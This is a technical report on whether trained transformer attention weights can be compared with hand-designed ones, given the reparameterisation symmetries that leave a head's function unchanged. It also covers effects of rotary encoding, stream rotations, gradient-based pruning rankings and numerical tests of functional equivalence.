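# Comparing learned attention weights with hand-designed ones when different weights can compute the same function

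## Attention weights, hand-designed weights and the question of comparing them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. Its characteristic part is the attention layer, which moves information between positions in a text. What the layer does depends on a few matrices of numbers. Usually a training process sets these numbers, adjusting them in small steps to improve the model's predictions. A person can also work them out by hand so that the layer carries out a known procedure, and much of transformer theory consists of such constructions. The trained and hand-designed matrices often look very different even when both solve the same task, so it is unclear what anyone can conclude about a trained model's procedure by looking at its weights.

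### The parts of an attention head

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The model then keeps one running vector per position, and every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers, since it does no processing itself. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into predictions.

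An attention layer contains one or more heads, which work in parallel. Each head has four matrices: query (W_Q), key (W_K), value (W_V) and output (W_O). Write x_m for the residual stream at position m, laid out as a row of d numbers. The head multiplies x_m by W_Q to get a query and x_n by W_K to get a key, and the dot product of the two is the score between positions m and n:

```
score(m, n) = x_m W_Q W_K^T x_n^T
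```

The softmax function then turns all the scores for position m into positive proportions that sum to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. These proportions form the attention pattern. Its entry in row m and column n gives how much position m draws on position n or, in the usual phrase, attends to it. Most language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever n comes after m, so that no position draws on later ones. Finally the head averages the values x_n W_V in the proportions of the pattern, and W_O maps the average back to d numbers. If X is the matrix whose rows are x_1, x_2 and so on, the whole head is:

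```
A       = softmax(X W_Q W_K^T X^T)      (the attention pattern)
head(X) = A X W_V W_O
```

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. Standard implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the query vector's dimension. *Tracr* folds that constant into the query-key product, and the formulas here do the same.

The four matrices enter the formula only in pairs. The product W_Q W_K^T, the query-key matrix, determines where a position attends, and the product W_V W_O, the value-output matrix, determines what the head copies from there and writes. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a layer typically had 12 heads with queries of length 64, so d was 768. One query-key matrix has nearly 590,000 entries, though its rank is at most 64. Nobody can understand a matrix this large at a glance, which is partly why it is tempting to use a hand-designed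 one as a template.

### Two meanings of "attention weights"

The phrase "attention weights" has two uses in this literature. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for programming transformers by hand, uses it for the output of the softmax. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the parameter matrix inside the softmax. Here the phrase always means the parameters. They stay fixed once training ends, whereas the softmax output, or attention pattern, changes with every input.

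This report compares parameters, and attention patterns are only indirect evidence about them. If two heads receive the same vectors but produce different patterns, their query-key matrices differ in a way that affects attention. Matching patterns are weaker evidence, because two different matrices can produce the same pattern on the plotted inputs and different patterns on others. The pattern also does not reflect the value-output matrix.

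### A head designed by hand

A simple and useful attention head makes each position attend to the position before it. In a small example, each sequence has four tokens drawn from a vocabulary of two, a and b, and the residual stream has eight numbers at each position. The first two numbers hold the token in one-hot form, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1). The next four hold the position, also in one-hot form. The last two start at zero.

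The query-key matrix is then 8 by 8, and it is zero everywhere except in the 4 by 4 block that compares positions with positions:

```
        n=1  n=2  n=3  n=4
m=1      0    0    0    0
m=2      1    0    0    0
m=3      0    1    0    0
m=4      0    0    1    0
```

Because the position vectors are one-hot, the score between positions m and n is the entry in row m and column n of the block. The block's ones are just below the diagonal, so each position gives its highest score to the one before it. To get the four separate matrices, we can put this block in the four position rows of W_Q and the identity matrix in the same rows of W_K.

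As it stands the head is blurry. The scores for the fourth position are 0, 0, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.48 for the third position and 0.17 for each of the others. The remedy is to multiply the whole query-key matrix by a large number. Lindner and colleagues use 100 by default, and with that factor and a causal mask the attention pattern is, to any precision worth printing:

```
        n=1  n=2  n=3  n=4
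m=1      1    0    0    0
m=2      1    0    0    0
m=3      0    1    0    0
m=4      0    0    1    0
```

The first position has no predecessor, and the mask lets it attend only to itself. A factor of 100 is larger than necessary. Yang and colleagues show that if the top score exceeds every other score by log(8N), where N is the maximum length, a retrieved value of 0 or 1 has an error of at most a quarter, so rounding recovers the correct value. For four positions, the required lead is about 3.5, which is enough for the fourth position to put 0.91 of its attention on the third.

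The head copies the previous token. W_V selects the first two numbers of the stream, which encode the token, and W_O writes them into the two empty places at the end. On the input abba, positions two, three and four receive a, b and b. A head adds to the stream without overwriting anything, so each position also keeps its own token, and a later layer can read both the current token and the previous one from a single position.

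The row convention matters when comparing matrices from different papers. Transposing the block above would move each position's top score to its successor. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, which transposes all four matrices of a head. Their query-key product is still the same as the one here, but their value-output product is transposed.

Yang and colleagues also describe a version of this head in which the stream holds the numbers n and n² for each position, and the query-key matrix produces the score 2(m−1)n − n². For the fourth position the scores are 5, 8, 9 and 8, again with the peak on the third, and after enough scaling the pattern is the one printed above. This version needs only a few numbers per position however long the text is, while the one-hot version needs as many numbers per position as there are positions, so the two query-key matrices differ in size. The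 previous-token head therefore has no single hand-designed version. Even with the encoding held fixed, one can rotate W_Q and W_K together and get an equivalent head, as noted in a set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

### Why people design weights

Weights are most often designed by hand to prove that an architecture can do a task, since one set of weights that does it is enough. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) gives such a proof for n-gram models, which predict each token from the n−1 tokens before it. The proof assigns each of those earlier positions its own head, so head 1 attends one position back, head 2 attends two positions back, and so on. Only the query matrix differs from head to head. This kind of proof does not show whether training would ever find those weights. Many constructions also assume hard attention, an idealised softmax that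 puts all the weight on the top score, and apply to real softmax only through the sort of scaling described above.

Other people design weights to learn or teach. In the exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the reader writes individual weights for several heads, including one that attends to the previous token. vgel.me's *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* goes through an entire model that continues the sequence aabaabaab. The model's single head splits attention evenly between the current token and the one before. The values are +1 for a and −1 for b, so the average is 1 after aa, when the next token should be b, and 0 after ab or ba, when it should be a.

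A further reason is to obtain models whose workings are known from the start. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as the feed-forward layers do. A "select" operation marks the pairs of positions that satisfy some rule, which corresponds to an attention pattern, and an "aggregate" operation averages values over the marked positions. The previous-token head is a select with the rule "index equals my index minus one", followed by an aggregate over the tokens. Weiss and colleagues did not turn RASP programs into actual weights. Lindner and colleagues did this with Tracr, a compiler from RASP to transformers. Tracr traces the program into a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and turns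 every select into a query-key matrix and the matching aggregate into a value-output matrix. It then distributes these matrices over layers and gives each variable its own block of the residual stream. Researchers can test an interpretability tool, a method for working out what a network does internally, by running it on the compiled model and checking its answer against the program.

More recently, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes collections of 121 and 86 RASP programs for such purposes. It notes that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need and a much larger embedding than usual. Lindner and colleagues themselves regard success on compiled models as "a minimum bar", because real models store their variables less neatly.

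### Has the trained model learned the same thing?

In an early test, Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight tasks, such as reversing a sequence or counting how often each token occurs, and trained ordinary transformers of the size each program required. The best of four models per task reached between 96% and 100% accuracy, but the attention patterns clearly resembled the program's on only one task, a version of the counting task with a marker token at the start. On reversal the match was partial. The head in the second layer matched the program, but the head in the first layer, which in the program computes the sequence's length by attending evenly to everything, gave more weight to the last position. For three of the harder tasks, the researchers then trained new models with an extra penalty for departing from the program's patterns. These models learned similar patterns and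 passed 99% accuracy, which showed that the architecture could implement the designed patterns even though ordinary training had not produced them.

This comparison of attention patterns can show that some trained heads do something different from the designed ones, but matching patterns do not establish that the weights match. It also does not separate minor differences from important ones. When Weiss and colleagues removed a layer from the sorting model, accuracy barely fell, and the trained model appeared to count the occurrences of each token and build the sorted output from the counts. The RASP program uses a different algorithm, which works out where each token belongs and moves it there.

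Lindner and colleagues found a milder case. They took a compiled sorting model, froze its weights, and trained only a projection that compressed its residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed around 0.8. The cause was a variable holding each token's target position, which the compiled model stored as a one-hot vector and the compressed model seemed to store as a single number. The steps of the procedure plausibly survived and only the encoding changed. A rotated pair of query and key matrices is milder still, since only the coordinates in which the head computes its dot products change.

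The literature contains three views on whether a trained model has learned the same thing as a hand-designed one when both do the same task but their matrices look different. The first is that learned weights match the design once one removes the differences that do not affect the function. In support of this, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, found that trained position blocks converge to off-diagonal matrices of the kind printed above when each token depends on its predecessor. The second view is that training usually finds some other solution, so inspecting the weights with the design in mind is misleading. Alur and colleagues, for example, trained a model whose weights differ from those in their own proof, although both solve the task. The third view is that one must translate weights into another form before reading them,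 such as the RASP-like programs that *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers from ordinary trained models.

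## Why different matrices can compute the same attention

All three views depend on which differences between two sets of weights matter. Many differences have no effect on attention, because infinitely many pairs of W_Q and W_K produce the same query-key matrix.

### Changes inside one head

Take any square matrix U that has an inverse and is as wide as the head's query vectors. Replace W_Q by W_Q U, and replace W_K by W_K U^(-T), where U^(-T) is the inverse of U, transposed. The query-key matrix then comes out as before:

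```
(W_Q U)(W_K U^(-T))^T = W_Q U U^(-1) W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T
```

The scores, the attention pattern and the head's output therefore stay the same for every input. A reparameterisation is a change of weights that does not change the computed function. Two sets of weights are functionally equivalent on a stated set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in that set.

A two-dimensional head is enough to see the effect. Suppose the stream holds only a one-hot token, a = (1, 0) or b = (0, 1), and W_Q and W_K are both the identity matrix. Each position then gives a score of 1 to positions with the same token and 0 to the others. Now let U have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1):

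```
              by hand      after the change
W_Q            1  0             2  1
               0  1             1  1

W_K            1  0             1 -1
               0  1            -1  2

W_Q W_K^T      1  0             1  0
               0  1             0  1
```

The query for a is now (2, 1), and the keys for a and b are (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The dot products are 2 − 1 = 1 and −2 + 2 = 0, the same scores as before. Someone who saw only the new W_K could easily conclude that the head treats a and b as opposites, since their keys point in nearly opposite directions. But the same two keys were at right angles in the original, so the angle between them depends on the choice of U.

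Attention scores stay the same when W_Q is multiplied by any invertible matrix U and W_K by U^(-T), as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) lists the familiar special cases: reordering the head's internal dimensions, rotating them, or scaling W_Q up and W_K down by the same factor. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows only a rotation that multiplies both matrices, on the ground that the score is an ordinary dot product. For a rotation, U^(-T) equals U, so both matrices get the same factor, but the scores can be preserved without this restriction.

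The same is true of the value and output matrices. Replacing W_V with W_V N and W_O with N^(-1) W_O, for any invertible N, leaves the head's output unchanged, because N cancels in A X W_V N N^(-1) W_O. This works for any attention pattern A, since A mixes positions from the left while N acts on the right. The layer then sums its heads' outputs, so 12 heads can be put in any of about 479 million orders without changing the result, and head 3 of one trained model has no special relation to head 3 of another.

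Many implementations also add constant bias vectors to the queries, keys and values. Morrow shows that the query and key biases must change along with their matrices, to b_Q U and b_K U^(-T), or the function will change. The key bias, however, has no effect on the attention pattern. It appears in two terms of the score, x_m W_Q b_K^T and b_Q b_K^T, and neither depends on n. Each adds the same amount to all the scores of position m, which does not change the softmax output. In Morrow's training runs on a small GPT-style model, the gradient of the key bias was numerically zero under every optimiser setting. Value biases are redundant too. Since the proportions in an attention pattern sum to 1, each head's value bias adds the same vector b_V W_O at every position, and the layer's output bias can absorb it.

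### A theorem on what else is possible

These changes might be only a sample of what is possible. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that for an ordinary attention layer they are the complete set, and Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate the theorem. Suppose two layers give the same output for sequences of every length and for every real-valued input. Then they have the same number of heads, and one can turn the first layer into the second by reordering the heads and choosing one U and one N for each. The theorem has two conditions, which both layers must meet:

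- The matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O of every head have full rank, which here means a rank equal to the head size.
- No two heads in the same layer have the same query-key matrix.

The collection of all reparameterisations of an architecture is its symmetry group, so the theorem gives the symmetry group of an attention layer.

The proof uses a lemma that heads with different query-key matrices cannot cancel each other on every input. If a layer's heads all have different query-key matrices and the layer always outputs zero, then all its value-output matrices are zero. The proof compares two layers by putting the heads of both into one large layer and reversing the sign of the second layer's value-output matrices. If the two layers compute the same function, the large layer always outputs zero. A head whose query-key matrix occurred only once would then need a zero value-output matrix, which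 the rank condition rules out. Each head must therefore share its query-key matrix with a head of the other layer, and their original value-output matrices must be equal to cancel. Finally, by a standard result in linear algebra, two full-rank factorisations of the same matrix differ only by an invertible matrix in the middle.

Both conditions are necessary. Two heads with the same query-key matrix produce the same attention pattern, so only the sum of their value-output matrices matters, and some of the copying can be moved from one head to the other. If a column of W_Q is zero, the matching column of W_K has no effect and can contain any values.

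Randomly initialised matrices satisfy the theorem's conditions, so Tran, Vo and colleagues regard the conditions as harmless in practice, but hand-designed matrices can violate them. The previous-token head described earlier breaks the rank condition. In a sequence of four, no position has the fourth as its predecessor, so the fourth column of that head's W_Q is zero and the fourth column of its W_K can take any values without changing the attention. A fair comparison between a learned head and a designed one has to allow for this additional freedom. The theorem also covers only one layer, and Tran, Bui and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries of a deep model.

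### How large the freedom is

In a layer with d = 768 and heads of size 64, each of a head's four matrices has 768 × 64 entries, so the head has 196,608 parameters. U is a 64 by 64 matrix, and almost any choice of its 4,096 entries makes it invertible. N adds another 4,096 entries. The head's parameters can therefore vary along 8,192 dimensions, about 4% of the total, without changing its function. Morrow's general formula for this share is 1/(2H), where H is the number of heads of the usual size, so the share would be half in a layer with one full-width head.

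Four per cent is enough to change every entry of all four matrices. Suppose U is the inverse of the 64 by 64 block formed by any 64 linearly independent rows of W_Q. Multiplying W_Q by U on the right turns those rows into the identity matrix, and a compensating change to W_K keeps the head's computation the same. Choosing different rows would put the diagonal of ones somewhere else, so a clean pattern in W_Q alone is poor evidence about what a head does.

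### How position encoding changes the count

Sinusoidal encoding, used in the original transformer, adds a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token's embedding. This changes the vectors that enter the head, but W_Q and W_K still affect the scores only through their product. Tran, Bui and colleagues conclude that the symmetry group is the same as without encoding.

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, is common in recent language models and works inside the head. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and turns the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane turns at its own speed. The score then depends on the distance between the two positions:

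```
score(m, n) = x_m W_Q R_(m-n) W_K^T x_n^T
```

Here R_(m-n) is the matrix that applies all the planar rotations for that distance. The earlier change of weights turns the middle of this formula into U R_(m-n) U^(-1). Because R_(m-n) now sits between U and U^(-1), they cancel only if U commutes with the rotations, meaning that U R_k = R_k U for every distance k.

Few matrices U commute with all of RoPE's rotations. In a head of size 64, RoPE rotates 32 planes at different speeds, so such a U cannot mix one plane with another. Within each plane it can only rotate and scale, which is described by two numbers. The query-key freedom therefore shrinks from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The value-output freedom remains at 4,096 because RoPE does not rotate the values.

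The U of the worked example, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), is not one of the permitted matrices. When the distance is zero, R is the identity and the changed head gives the old scores. At a distance where the plane has made a quarter turn, the matrix between x_m and x_n is different:

```
W_Q R W_K^T      by hand      after the change
                  0 -1             3 -5
                  1  0             2 -3
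```

Two a's at that distance scored 0 before and score 3 now, even though W_Q W_K^T is the identity in both versions. Two rotary heads can therefore have the same query-key matrix and still compute different attention, so one has to compare the products W_Q R_k W_K^T over a range of distances.

Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix. The heads in a group must then also share one U. Llama-2-70B has 64 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups. By Morrow's formulas, its query-key freedom is 1,024 dimensions per layer, compared with 1,048,576 for a layer of the same size with neither grouping nor RoPE.

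### Rotating the whole residual stream

Another reparameterisation changes every layer at once by rotating the residual stream. The rotation can be any d by d matrix G with G G^T = I. Multiplying the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream by G on the right rotates every vector in the stream. Multiplying every matrix that reads from the stream, including the final matrix, by G^T on the left undoes the rotation, so the predictions stay the same.

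An attention head reads through W_Q, W_K and W_V and writes through W_O. Its two products become:

```
query-key matrix:      G^T (W_Q W_K^T) G
value-output matrix:   G^T (W_V W_O) G
```

Unlike the changes inside a head, a rotation of the stream alters these products. In the previous-token head, it would generally spread the ones below the diagonal across the whole 8 by 8 matrix. The position embeddings rotate with the stream, so multiplying the rotated query-key matrix by the rotated position embeddings on both sides still recovers the original 4 by 4 block. A heatmap of a query-key matrix in raw stream coordinates is therefore meaningful only if those coordinates are meaningful.

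Normalisation determines which matrices can serve as G. Most models rescale each vector before passing it to a layer. RMSNorm does this by dividing the vector by its length, up to a constant. Rotations preserve length, so applying one before or after RMSNorm gives the same result, which isn't true of a matrix that stretches some directions. LayerNorm, an older variant, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, ..., 1). Most rotations move that direction, so applying them before LayerNorm gives a different result from applying them after.

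Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (*SliceGPT*, 2024) proved the equivalence for models with RMSNorm and showed how to convert other models to use it. To convert a model, one folds the subtraction of the average into the embedding and every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and folds the normalisation's learned scales into the matrices that read from the stream. The converted model gives the same outputs as the original and allows any rotation of the stream.

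A model without normalisation would permit any invertible G. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, use this to remove a query matrix. If G is the combined W_Q of all the heads in a layer, then that layer's new query matrix is the identity. Because all layers share one stream, this works for only one layer at a time, and the proofs for whole models need additional assumptions, such as layers that share their weights. Karbevski and Mijoski also trained small GPT-style models from scratch with W_Q fixed to the identity in every layer. When they adjusted the scaling of the scores, the reduced model, with 117 million parameters, matched a standard one with 124 million. This suggests that a separate query matrix adds little to what such a model can learn. It does not prove that one could rewrite an existing trained model in this form, because normalisation restricts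 the choice of G.

Engineers have rotated the stream since 2024 to make models smaller. SliceGPT rotates it so that its coordinates line up with the directions in which the vectors vary most, then deletes the least important coordinates and the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2-70B while keeping 99% of its performance on test tasks.

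*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotations for quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A few very large entries usually spoil 4-bit storage, and a rotation spreads them over many coordinates. QuaRot also builds a rotation into each head's W_V and W_O. It cannot do the same with W_Q and W_K because RoPE acts between them, so it rotates queries and keys while the model runs. *GaugeQuant* (2026) does not use the few rotations that RoPE permits, because they have too few parameters to suppress large entries.

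In these methods, the rotation doesn't change the model's output, and the loss comes from deleting directions afterwards. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, choose which directions to delete partly by how strongly the model's output depends on them. At 30% compression, the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 60.6% to 49.4% with their method and to 47.4% with SliceGPT.

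### Extra freedom on restricted inputs

The theorem requires two layers to agree on every real-valued input. A working model's inputs are far more limited, and this allows differences that no choice of U, N or G can produce. Take the position block of the previous-token head, before any scaling, and add 3 to every entry of its first row, −2 to every entry of the third and 5 to every entry of the fourth:

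```
          by hand                   after the shift
      n=1  n=2  n=3  n=4         n=1  n=2  n=3  n=4
m=1    0    0    0    0           3    3    3    3
m=2    1    0    0    0           1    0    0    0
m=3    0    1    0    0          -2   -1   -2   -2
m=4    0    0    1    0           5    5    6    5
```

The fourth position's scores were 0, 0, 1 and 0 and are now 5, 5, 6 and 5. The common factor e^5 cancels in the softmax, so the attention pattern is unchanged. In a heatmap, however, the right-hand block looks like horizontal stripes, and the diagonal of ones is hard to see.

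In general, let M be a query-key matrix, u any column of d numbers and 1 the column of d ones. Then u 1^T is a matrix whose rows are each constant, and adding it to M has this effect:

```
x_m (M + u 1^T) x_n^T = x_m M x_n^T + (x_m u)(1^T x_n^T)
```

The last factor is the sum of the entries of x_n, which is always 1 for a one-hot vector. The added term is therefore x_m u, which depends on the attending position m but not on n. If the sums varied from vector to vector, the added term would vary with n and change the pattern, which is why the theorem does not include the shift.

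Every head's weights allow some shifts of this kind. Adding the same row vector b to every row of W_K changes the query-key matrix by W_Q b^T 1^T, which has the required form. On one-hot inputs, this is equivalent to adding a key bias, which has no effect on attention for the same reason. Adding a constant to a whole column, which produces a vertical stripe, does change the attention because it shifts one attended position's score relative to the others for every query.

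Tran, Bui and colleagues subtract the mean of each row of the query-key matrix to remove the shift before they match the heads of two models. The subtraction is exact only if the entries of every input vector add up to the same number. LayerNorm makes this sum zero once its learned scales and offsets have been moved into the weights.

The causal mask allows more entries to change without affecting attention. It overrides the six entries above the diagonal of the position block, and the first position can attend only to itself, whatever its row contains. In the other rows, only the differences between the usable entries matter. There is one such difference in the second row, two in the third and three in the fourth, so the attention pattern depends on six quantities, while the block has 16 entries. Even those six can vary considerably with little effect once the scores are large, since a score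 that leads the others by 50 or by 100 gets a proportion of 1 to any reasonable precision. In the full matrix, 28 of the 64 entries only ever multiply zeros, because the last two places of the eight-number stream are empty when the head reads it.

### Three kinds of agreement

Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs can therefore agree in three ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

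Exact reparameterisation is the strongest form of equivalence. The weights differ only by some U and N in each head, by the order of the heads, or by a rotation of the residual stream, and the attention scores and patterns are the same on every input. If a learned head is related to a designed one in this way, training has produced the same design.

Agreement only on the inputs that occur is a weaker condition, because heads that meet it can still differ on unusual inputs. Suppose an experimenter doubles the position vector of the third position in the previous-token head's input. With the unscaled block as designed, the fourth position's scores become 0, 0, 2 and 0, so the third position leads by 2. With the shifted block they become 5, 5, 12 and 5, a lead of 7, even though the two heads are indistinguishable on every ordinary sequence. Longer sequences and unseen tokens can also separate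 such heads. Researchers who test hypotheses about circuits by editing a model's internal vectors, a common method, routinely produce unusual inputs.

In the remaining case, different procedures produce equal outputs, and the attention patterns already differ on ordinary inputs. For example, the sorting model appeared to count tokens, whereas the RASP program moved each one to its place. When its conditions hold, the theorem rules this out for a single attention layer that must agree on all real inputs. Different procedures can therefore produce equal outputs only if the inputs are restricted or the work is divided among several layers, and both are true of trained language models.

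Whether two computations count as the same also depends on what one wants to explain. In *Architecture Before the Formula*, Rosario Freytes (2026) separates the function a system computes from the process it uses to compute it, and argues that no single standard of sameness is right for every scientific question. The two versions of the worked example are the same process if only the scores count as steps, but different processes if the queries and keys count too. The scores are the better choice for judging whether training has found a design, because nothing outside the head receives a query or a key. A study of how the weights will change with further training would also have to track the queries and keys, since heads that compute the same function can change differently under the same optimiser.

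### What the changes preserve

Some properties of the weights do not change under these transformations, so they are safe to compare. The most useful are the rank and singular values of a product of weight matrices. The singular values measure how strongly the product stretches vectors along its principal directions.

| Property | U and N inside a head | Rotation of the stream | Row shift, one-hot inputs |
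|---|---|---|---|
| Entries and zeros of the four matrices | change | change | change in W_Q or W_K |
| Sizes (norms) of the four matrices | change | same | change in W_Q or W_K |
| Query-key matrix | same | changes | changes |
| Value-output matrix | same | changes | same |
| Rank of the query-key matrix | same | same | can change by one |
| Singular values of the query-key matrix | same | same | change |
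| Attention pattern and output | same | same | same on these inputs |

The entries for U assume the head has no rotary encoding (RoPE). With RoPE, U must also preserve W_Q R_k W_K^T for every distance k.

Replacing sparse W_Q and W_K with an equivalent pair typically removes their zeros. In the worked example, each matrix began with two zeros and ended with none, and the sum of the squares of its entries rose from 2 to 7. A designer usually puts in as many zeros as possible, but training has no comparable tendency to produce them, so dense learned factors are weak evidence against a design. Equivalent query-key matrices must have equal singular values, but equal singular values don't prove equivalence, because two matrices can stretch by the same amounts in quite different directions.

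Measurements that use the factors separately can go wrong in the same way. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied this for gradients, which give the rate at which a model's error changes with each weight. Researchers often treat a head with large gradients as important and prune, or delete, the heads with small ones. But the gradient with respect to W_Q is the gradient with respect to the product, multiplied by W_K. If one multiplies W_Q by c and divides W_K by c, the query gradient shrinks by a factor of c and the key gradient grows by the same factor. With q and k for the original sizes of the two gradients, the head's combined score is:

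```
S(c) = sqrt( q²/c² + k² c² )
```

A head's score has no upper limit as c grows. If all the heads have nonzero gradients, we can therefore put them in any order and raise each head's score above the previous one's. By Kim's theorem, the heads can be given any ranking without changing the function.

Kim rescaled the heads of trained models, checked that the predictions stayed the same and recomputed the head rankings. In 66 tests on layers of language classifiers, the median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In the most extreme pruning test, on a sentiment classifier, the two rankings agreed on 18 of the 22 heads to delete. The two versions of the model made identical predictions before the deletions, but afterwards one had an accuracy of 50.92%, roughly what guessing would achieve, and the other had 94.84%.

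Kim chose the scale factors in these tests, and the imbalances in real models are smaller. Equalising the sizes of the paired matrices in eight public models required scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Even mild rescaling made a difference of almost 18 percentage points to accuracy after pruning on one task, but less than one point on another. The theorem alone shows that a raw gradient ranking is not a property of the function, but the risk of relying on that ranking for a particular model depends on how unbalanced its weights are.

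Several alternatives gave the same ranking before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. One is to switch off each head in turn and measure how the output changes. Another is to equalise the sizes of the paired matrices before computing gradients. Kim also derives a score from the gradient of the product, which no invertible U can affect. However, a consistent ranking is not always a good one, and Kim notes that pruning by the gradients of the equalised matrices can still damage a model.

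All of these equivalences hold in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In one of Kim's tests on GPT-2-large, rescaling the queries and keys changed the most likely next token in 0.0492% of cases, whereas without rounding it would have changed none.

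## How sameness is tested numerically

Two models that compute the same function can still give slightly different outputs because of rounding, so a test of sameness cannot require identical numbers. Tests range from comparing outputs on a few inputs to proving a bound on the difference for all inputs. Stronger tests take more work, and so far researchers have applied the strongest only to small or specially prepared models.

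### Comparing outputs

If a task has few possible inputs, one can test them all. The previous-token head reads four tokens from a vocabulary of two, so running all 16 sequences shows whether a learned head gives the same outputs on that task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task has 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million, and four was the longest length they could feasibly test in full. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 four-token sequences.

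Larger tasks require sampling, which easily misses rare errors. Suppose a trained model agrees with a design except on one input in 100,000, and we compare the two on 10,000 random inputs:

```
P(no disagreement found) = 0.99999^10,000 ≈ e^(-0.1) ≈ 0.905
```

The faulty model passes about nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of catching the error, we need about 300,000 random inputs. In general, if n independent random tests all pass, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. This bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. A random sampler almost never produces a long sequence of one repeated token, so it makes sense to add such cases by hand, along with ties and the shortest and longest sequences allowed.

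A comparison should report the largest difference as well as the mean. If two models agree exactly on 99,999 of 100,000 inputs and differ by 1 on the other, the mean difference is 0.00001, which looks like rounding error, but the largest is 1. For language models, log-probabilities are the best quantities to compare, since adding a constant to all the raw scores before the final softmax changes the scores but not the predictions. Comparing only the most likely token is a much weaker test, because two models can agree on that token everywhere while one gives it a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99.

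Exact equality is too much to ask because computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has about seven. Every operation rounds its result, so the order of operations matters:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000 = 0      (32-bit arithmetic)
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

Adding 1 to 100 million in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic loses the 1, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. Two equivalent heads multiply and add different numbers to compute the same function, so rounding usually makes their outputs differ in the last digits. Later layers can enlarge the difference.

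In *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026) check whether two software libraries run the same model in the same way. They consider a direct comparison of outputs unreliable because small numerical differences accumulate. Their tool, Emerge, compares the two computations piece by piece. It treats two intermediate results as possibly equal if they match within a default tolerance of 10^-2, then looks for a general rule that would explain the match and checks that rule with a logic solver or randomised tests. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers later confirmed.

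A tolerance of 10^-2 is reasonable for finding candidates but loose for a final verdict. To choose a stricter one, we can apply a random rotation to both the queries and keys of each head in one model and record the largest change in its output. The rotation leaves the function the same, so this change is rounding error, and a tolerance about ten times larger leaves some margin. It is best to fix the tolerance before running the real comparison. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic is also useful because it shrinks rounding errors by a factor of several hundred million but leaves a real difference between the models unchanged.

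If two models pass an output test, their outputs agree on the tested inputs to within the tolerance, and frequent errors on similar inputs are unlikely. The models may still use different procedures. For example, the sorting model that apparently counted tokens would pass.

### The analytic argument

In principle, testing a small set of inputs can support a much stronger conclusion when the functions are real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and softmax are real-analytic, and so is any function built by adding, multiplying or composing such functions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer with a smooth activation function, such as GELU, is real-analytic in its parameters and input embeddings together.

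By the identity theorem, which *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (2023) states in a convenient form, two analytic functions that agree on a nonempty open subset of a connected domain agree on the whole domain. A small ball is enough, such as all inputs within 0.001 of the embeddings of a particular text. Two smooth transformers that agree exactly on such a ball must agree on every real-valued input of the same length. If both consist of a single attention layer and the agreement holds at every length, the theorem from the previous section implies, under its conditions, that their weights differ only by a reparameterisation.

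In exact arithmetic, comparing two analytic functions at one random input would almost always be enough to tell whether they are identical. If they differ, the points where they agree have measure zero, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them. This argument can fail for functions that are not analytic. For example, the activation function ReLU, max(0, x), equals the constant function 0 when x is negative but not when x is positive.

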